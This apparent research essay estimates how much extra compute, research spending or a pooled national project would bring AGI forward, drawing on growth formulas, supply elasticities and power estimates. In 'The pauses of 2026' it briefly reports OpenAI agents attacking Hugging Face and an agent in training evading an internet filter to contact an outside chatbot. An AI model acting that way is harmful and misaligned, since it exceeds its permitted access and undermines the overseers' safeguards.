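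The right value of G is uncertain. Berg and Ho use 4 for the largest training runs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5. Total computing capacity has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 10 because it also counts better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips.

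| Yearly growth G | 10% more compute | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (an invented slowdown) | 86 days | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.6 (all computing capacity) | 36 days | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 4 (largest training runs) | 25 days | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 5 (largest training runs, higher estimate) | 22 days | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| 10 (including better algorithms) | 15 days | 4 months | 1 year |

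The formula fits Berg and Ho's estimates. They expect pooling to bring AGI one year sooner and a full national project to bring it two years sooner. At G = 4, those gains correspond to fourfold and 16-fold increases in compute.

The extra compute also has to last. If a government only brings forward orders that companies would have placed a year later, compute will be no higher after that year than it would have been anyway.

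Growth in training compute may slow soon. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, a G of 4 would fall to about 2.9, and doubling compute would gain eight months instead of six. Epoch AI also points out that very large data centres take one to three years to build. Each extra chip would gain more time in a slowdown, but if a shortage of chips or buildings caused it, those chips would also be harder to get.

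### Faster growth every year

A lasting rise in G saves much more time than a one-off increase in compute. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's compute. At G = 4, developers reach it in 5.0 years, and a one-off 10% increase in compute saves 25 days. If G rises by 10% to 4.4, they reach it in 4.7 years, nearly four months sooner. But the programme then has to add 10% to the industry's compute in the first year, 21% in the second and about 60% by the fifth.

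METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a similar difference for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes on 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates that halving the horizon once would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years. If the horizon took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

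Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they applied it to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

That forecast is now somewhat dated because OpenAI has since increased its planned compute. The model also assumes that only compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms, so it can't be used to estimate what more researchers would add. As a partial test, the three authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, though the gains may have been levelling off in the largest models.

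### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Researchers agree that this progress is fast, but they disagree a lot about how fast:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024, initial training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 | Epoch AI |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | About 3.5 times | 2–40 | Whitfill and colleagues; Epoch AI |
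| Direct comparison of models, 2025 | 10 times | 2–400 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 | Epoch AI |
| Cheapest model at a given level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | | MIRI |

The direct comparison comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes its method as quite unreliable. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), measures how little compute a model needs to match older ones. Developers can train such models partly on the output of larger ones, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how fast the best models improve.

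Some of these gains may really come from compute. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested innovations on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as models get larger. Epoch AI reports that the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so any conclusion about frontier models requires extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

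If Gundlach and colleagues are right, extra compute helps more than it seems to, because it also makes existing algorithms work better. But Ho thinks better data matters too, partly because models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

A developer short of researchers might make up for it with more experiments, and one short of chips might choose its experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily it can do this. It is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If both inputs count equally, a simple formula for research effort is:

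research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Set both inputs to 1 and increase only compute:

| σ | Research effort with twice the compute | With ten times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |

The value of σ makes little difference when compute doubles, unless σ is close to zero, but it matters a great deal when compute grows by a very large factor. With σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many chips the developer buys.

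Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these changes give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that chips easily replace researchers.

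The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments need more compute as models grow. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the developer can also run more large experiments. Doubling a developer's total compute doesn't help either if its largest models also double in size, because it can still run only as many large experiments as before.

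The data are too weak to choose between the two. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second version therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant. If the ratio actually changed over the decade, that version's estimate could be badly wrong.

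### Days gained from each input

A σ of 1 is a reasonable middle case. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, each input's share of research spending then shows roughly how much 1% more of it adds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose that compute is the other two-thirds, that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, and that training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year:

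| What increases | Gain from 10% more | Gain from twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 5 days | 1.1 months |
| Compute for the final training run only | 14 days | 3.3 months |
| All compute | 23 days | 5.6 months |
| All compute and researchers | 28 days | 6.7 months |

On these assumptions, 10% more researchers would bring AGI forward by less than a week. The effect could be even smaller for average researchers, because salaries now make up a small part of some developers' spending. An exceptional researcher could contribute far more than an average one. The gains also take time to appear, because researchers first have to find better algorithms.

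The figure for the final training run is probably too high. According to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final runs and 90% for experiments. It could have doubled the compute for final runs by giving up a ninth of its experimental compute, but it chose not to, so a larger run must be worth less without the experiments that prepare for it.

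### When AI does the research

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next model. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. They multiply three numbers, and the feedback is self-sustaining if the result is above 1:

return to research × research gained per capability point × capability gained from efficiency

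A capability point is one point on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI models. The first number is about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, and the third is about 6.5. Each additional point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Claude models by 2026. The models improved by about 16 points over that period, which implies a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. If productivity only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point.

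However, the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the first number is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the engineers' reports. If much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, the threshold is higher. METR (2026), whose researchers worked on the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

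Forethought, a research organisation, argues that software progress could speed up sharply because it wouldn't have to wait for chip factories. If that happens before 2030, a chip factory that a government funds in 2027 would open too late to affect when AGI arrives. But if research still needs large experiments, the factory's chips would remain valuable.

### Steps that money cannot shorten much

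Some research has to happen in sequence. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment still contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Researchers then have to study the results before choosing the next experiment. Adding researchers helps less and less, because they increasingly duplicate each other's work.

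A developer that already knows what to do still needs about three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI. Before that run, companies test ideas at several sizes and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of such delays. The company began large trial runs about a year before the real training run, according to the website Timewell. Engineers started from GPT-4's design and added changes one at a time to check that each still worked at a larger size. Alex Paino, who helped train the model, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's chief system architect also said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4, according to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*.

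GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than OpenAI had expected, according to Berg and Ho. It came out in February 2025, two years after GPT-4, and already lagged behind competitors in some respects (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). More chips might have shortened the final run, but they would have done less to shorten the year of trials.

Trials like these can halve the benefit of a sudden increase in compute. Suppose a developer receives 16 times as much compute today, then needs a year for trial runs and three months for the real run, so it finishes in 15 months. Without the extra compute, it would wait two years for the chips, do the trials in the meantime and finish in 27 months. The extra compute therefore saves 12 months, half the 24 that the formula gives.

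### The pauses of 2026

Safety failures also interrupted work at two developers in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber-security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

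OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and tests and other work in which the models used tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 5.5% in two weeks, so a complete two-week stop would cancel the gain from a programme that added that much. The real loss was probably smaller, because other work could continue and rival developers kept going. Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, which suggests that the interruptions did not delay the company for long.

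More money for chips would not have ended these pauses sooner. Better-isolated computers and more security staff might have prevented some of them, and would probably cost much less than buying 5% more compute. But if AI agents become harder to control as they improve, later pauses could last much longer.

### If present methods never reach AGI

Some critics doubt that present methods will lead to AGI at any scale. If they are right, extra compute would only produce larger models sooner, and they would still fall short of AGI. Lockwood calls OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", the regular improvements that developers had come to expect from larger training runs. He thinks its abilities did not justify its price, which was 10 to 15 times what customers paid for GPT-4o.

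Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that AI progress accelerated on three of four measures. But the acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the critics can fairly reply that it took a new training method as well as more compute.

A stronger objection is that AI may improve quickly only at tasks whose results are easy to check. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even automating AI research wouldn't be enough for superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could become very good at optimising code while improving much more slowly at judgement or at learning in unfamiliar settings. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

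Extra compute could still help if AGI needs a new idea. Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers may therefore need large models to discover which ideas work, though nobody can say how many days the extra compute would save in that case. If there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough, the 25 days saved by 10% more compute become an expected 15 days, plus any time the extra experiments save in finding a new method.

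## What an extra $100 billion a year would buy: estimates and a worked example

An extra $100 billion a year, spread across the market for AI hardware, would bring AGI about six days closer if supply responds to price as weakly as DRAM supply did in 2026. If suppliers could deliver everything buyers paid for, the gain would be about a month. The best-known estimate of the gain from a national project is two years, and nearly all of the difference comes from combining existing computing power in one project rather than from the size of the budget.

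### How the two-year estimate works

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so developers would reach that scale in the second half of 2029 without the project.

They calculate the size of the run in two ways. One starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA's at the height of Apollo:

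$244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 0.8 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, and 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work at 40% of their peak speed. The final 2 accounts for a shorter number format that doubles that speed.

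The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. If these kept growing on trend, American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware and have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho say that all of these chips, running for 100 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That looks too high, because an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so with the same 40% and number format the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which happens to be close to their headline figure.

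In the calculation from Nvidia's sales, the project takes control of 27 million chips that companies would have bought anyway, so it doesn't add any. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which accounts for about one of the two years. The second year needs another factor of nearly four. Since the number of chips is the same, this has to come from putting a much larger share of them into a single run.

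This second step is the weaker one. Any developer could already stop running experiments and serving customers for 100 days to train one very large model, but none does. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. A project that devoted all its compute to one run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP sooner, but its researchers would know less about how to use that compute.

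### Private buyers got there first

The imagined project would spend $732 billion over three years, about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone ($720–740 billion). A somewhat smaller share of this goes to hardware than Berg and Ho assumed. Servers and networking made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. But the four companies are still buying in one year most of what the project would have bought in three.

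The chips have arrived early too. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, triple the number a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If that growth rate and share both held, American data centres passed 27 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, more than a year ahead of the project's schedule.

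OpenAI might even get there alone. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have 27 million by the end of 2027. Its own forecast of its data-centre power is slower and implies closer to 19 million. OpenAI would use most of this capacity for customers and experiments, so it won't necessarily train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2027. Its growth still means that a government would now have to spend far more than the 2025 plan assumed, or take over what companies have built, to match the plan's hardware.

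Berg and Ho leave out price effects. This does no harm if the public money replaces private orders, because total demand stays the same, but then the money adds no chips. If it comes on top of private orders, prices rise. The budget calculation instead assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. In early 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a dollar bought no more computing in 2027 than in 2025, the same budget would pay for a run a quarter smaller.

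### The missing 11 gigawatts

The estimate of 7.4 GW for the project's power is too low. Berg and Ho start from 1,275 watts for each H100 and its share of the server, add 10% for cooling and other losses, and assume new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They then multiply by 0.4 because the chips would run at 40% utilisation. Without that last step, the project needs 18.5 GW.

The last step is hard to justify. Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. A chip waiting for data still draws much of its power, as do the memory and network it is waiting on. A small reduction would be fair, since servers seldom draw their full rating, but 60% is far too much. Aschenbrenner notes in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Situational Awareness, that data centres run continuously at close to maximum power. Epoch AI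 itself has since used a different method. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts each chip at its full installed power, which is 1,500 watts for an H100 in the worked example.

Other figures also point to well over 7.4 GW. OpenAI's 1.9 GW for 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 1.1 kilowatts each, or about 30 GW for 27 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that they need over 10 GW. That is about 0.7 kilowatts each, roughly what an H100 draws without the rest of its server. At that rate, 27 million would need 18 GW. Newer chips will need less power per H100-equivalent, but even with 2030 chips, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9 GW for a machine about three-quarters as powerful as the project's.

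The correction matters a great deal for a single site. Berg and Ho planned to use 8.8 GW of new gas plants due in 2027, which would cover less than half of 18.5 GW. They put the cost of the plants at about $8 billion. At 2026 turbine prices, 18.5 GW would cost about $55 billion, or 8% of the three-year budget. The project could still afford that, but it couldn't get the turbines by 2027.

The error hardly matters for a project that pools chips where they already are, because those chips already have power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the United States would add about 20 GW of AI capacity in 2026. Other counts are lower, but even at half that rate, the country would add 18.5 GW in about two years of ordinary construction.

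### Aschenbrenner's case from 2024

A year before Berg and Ho, Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the case for even larger sums. He extrapolated the growth of training compute, about half an order of magnitude a year, and projected a 10 GW cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars in about 2028 and a 100 GW cluster costing over $1 trillion in about 2030. The larger cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity generation, and he thought building it might take a national consortium.

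Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts have been fairly accurate, if anything too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the annual rate will approach $1 trillion. He expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents, while the target for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, was about 1.4 million. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. There is little sign so far of the government project he expected, in which a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

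Aschenbrenner forecast private spending well, which weakens the case for public spending. Situational Awareness states that willingness to spend "doesn’t even seem to be the binding constraint" and names power as the largest one. It also says a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. Amazon alone plans to invest more than twice that in 2026. To relieve the power shortage, Aschenbrenner proposes natural gas and faster permits, which cost a government little. His main reasons for a state project are security and control, which don't depend on the project being faster.

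He has good historical evidence that such sums are possible. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors put about 40% of a year's British GDP into railways, and countries at war have borrowed more than a year's GDP. But the railway example shows that private capital can sometimes pay for a huge project alone. War finance is the better precedent for a state programme, but borrowing on that scale would require voters and lenders to see AGI as an emergency.

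### What pooling would gain now

OpenAI used roughly 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The gain from pooling compute depends on whose chips the project can get.

| What the project pools | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Time gained at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the five leading developers use | About 3.5 times | 11 months |
| Berg and Ho's estimate | 4–5 times | 12–14 months |
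| Chips that the five largest cloud owners hold | About 6.7 times | 16 months |

The top row adds up Epoch AI's rough estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory. The estimate for DeepMind is the most uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The bottom row uses the 71% of the world's compute that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own, by Epoch AI's count. Taking all of it would mean shutting down Instagram's recommendations and most of the cloud business, so a real project would probably be closer to the top row.

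The market is also pooling some compute without government help. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, about tenfold from growth in the world's stock and fourfold from a larger share of it. If one company did quadruple its share, a government would have very little left to pool. A doubling is more plausible, and it would cut the 16 months in the table to about ten.

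The gain would also be delayed. If the first big run needed a year of trials, as GPT-4.5 did, a project that received four times the compute overnight would finish no earlier than a developer growing at the normal rate, because that developer would have as many chips by the time its own trials ended. A fourfold step may need less than a year of preparation, and a project with more chips can run more trials at once. But the project would gain a full year's lead only on later runs, so pooling helps least if AGI is very close.

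Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why a merged project could lose time, including more bureaucracy, less innovation with fewer competitors, and Chinese attempts to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of these delays, but we can calculate how large a slowdown would cancel the gain from pooling. If AGI is four years away and pooling saves one year, the project has three years of work left. Doing that work 25% more slowly than the companies would have cancels the gain. If AGI is two years away, the slowdown would have to be 50%. A government merger of five rival companies could easily slow the work by 25% for the first year, though perhaps not for four. Sebastien Laye writes in the Washington Examiner that the government planned and scheduled the Manhattan and Apollo projects itself, while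 most leading AI researchers now work for companies.

China could also pool its companies' computing. They had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, so a project with all of them would still have had less than OpenAI, though much more than the biggest Chinese developer had alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a national project would alarm other countries and could fail in many ways. It also points out that one project is easier to stop than several, so a government that pooled computing to go faster might later use the same arrangement to slow down.

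### A hundred billion dollars across the market

Now suppose that the government leaves the companies alone and simply adds money. Private buyers spend $725 billion a year, and a programme adds $100 billion of new spending every year, in the same proportions. Compute grows fourfold a year, and compute alone decides when AGI arrives. Putting the price formula into the time formula gives:

days gained = 365 × e ÷ (1 + e) × ln(825 ÷ 725) ÷ ln 4

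where e is the supply elasticity. Spending rises by 13.8%. With e = 0.2, prices rise by 11.4% and the quantity of hardware by only 2.2%, which is about six days of normal growth. With e = 1, the quantity rises by 6.7%, and the gain is 17 days. With unlimited supply at constant prices, it rises by the full 13.8%, and the gain is 34 days.

If everybody gets 2.2% more hardware, frontier developers also get 2.2% more, even though they use less than half of the world's compute.

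| Case | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion on top of $725 billion | 6 days | 17 days | 34 days |
| Only half of it additional | 3 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| Private spending of $1 trillion | 4 days | 13 days | 25 days |
| Compute only doubles each year | 11 days | 34 days | 68 days |
| Compute doubles, and private spending is a quarter lower | 15 days | 44 days | 89 days |
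| $244 billion, as at Apollo's peak | 13 days | 38 days | 76 days |
| All $100 billion to one developer that spends $50 billion | 8.6 months | 8.9 months | 9.5 months |
| Pooling four to five times one developer's compute | 12–14 months | 12–14 months | 12–14 months |

The 0.2 column fits the first year best, though the gain is less than two days with the lower DRAM estimate of 0.05. The middle column is a reasonable guess for a programme lasting several years, since suppliers can open new plants in that time. Nobody can guarantee that the last column will hold for chips.

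Private spending is likely to grow quickly, and the public programme would have to grow as fast as the market to keep its effect. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX alone plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua, an increase almost twice the size of the $100 billion programme.

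Each public dollar has more effect when private investment grows more slowly, because it is a larger share of the total and the extra chips it buys would otherwise take longer to arrive. Private growth could slow without a crash. Epoch AI expects that, within several years, the leading developers will have no more of other companies' compute to take over. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, which seems impossible unless AI has already transformed the economy. Bank of America's forecast also implies that the cloud companies would spend about $163 billion more than they take in. If lenders refused to cover that gap, $100 billion of public money would fill most of it.

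Even with unlimited supply, buying a whole year of progress on the open market would require total spending to quadruple, an extra $2.2 trillion a year. At a supply elasticity of 1, it would take nearly $11 trillion, over a third of US GDP. At 0.2, the formula gives a number far larger than the world economy.

### All of it to one developer

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Another $100 billion would triple that budget. At an elasticity of 0.2, its order would raise prices by 11.4%, so the larger budget would buy about 2.7 times as much computing and put OpenAI almost nine months ahead of schedule.

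Most of this computing would come from other companies. If rivals kept their budgets unchanged, each would get about 10% less computing and fall four weeks behind. AGI would come nine months sooner only if the chosen developer already led and could make good use of so much hardware. If the government picked the developer in third place, it might only make the race closer.

The supply of data centres would also limit what the money could buy. Patel's interviewer put the yearly price of a 1 GW data centre at $13 billion, so $100 billion would rent about 7.7 GW, four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No data-centre owner has that much unused capacity, so the government would have to pay owners to move out other tenants. The result would be close to pooling, except that pooling would mean ordering those tenants to share.

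### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that this year's spending provides computing this year, but Patel says that a good part of Google's 2026 budget goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and on buildings for 2027. If AGI arrives before the extra hardware does, the gain is zero. Extra compute also builds up gradually. When the stock quadruples in a year, a quarter of the year-end total was there at the start, so the first year of a programme delivers about three-quarters of the gain in the table.

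The model also leaves out research spending, which could be a better buy. With the invented payroll of $10 billion for 5,000 frontier researchers and an elasticity of 0.2, spending another $10 billion would bring in about 12% more people. If salaries are a third of the cost of developing models, this would gain about six days, as much as the chips would at ten times the price. If salaries have fallen to a tenth of the cost, which is plausible after two years of rapidly growing compute budgets, the gain would be less than two days. That is still about three times as much per dollar as the chips, but both gains are small.

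The example also assumes that a public programme would use its hardware as other buyers do, but governments may want it for something different. Lehane (2026), writing to Congress for OpenAI, asks for "strategic compute", a reserve of chips and data centres on which agencies could run the newest models. He cites a report that the White House had approved $9 billion for intelligence agencies to catch up on AI. If the government spent $9 billion a year on chips that only ran finished models, private buyers with fixed budgets would get about 1% fewer chips, and AGI would come about three days later.

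Spreading the money evenly is also the least efficient way to spend it on hardware. Packaging and HBM, not logic, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The whole HBM market was worth about $35 billion that year, so 10% more memory would have cost $3.5 billion at that year's prices. If memory was the only constraint, that would have allowed 10% more AI chips, a gain of 25 days. This is four times the gain from spreading $100 billion across the market.

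But the plants to make that memory did not exist in 2025, and a government would have had to pay for them two to four years earlier, when hardly anyone expected the shortage. By the time a plant it pays for now opens, the shortage may have moved to wafers or power.
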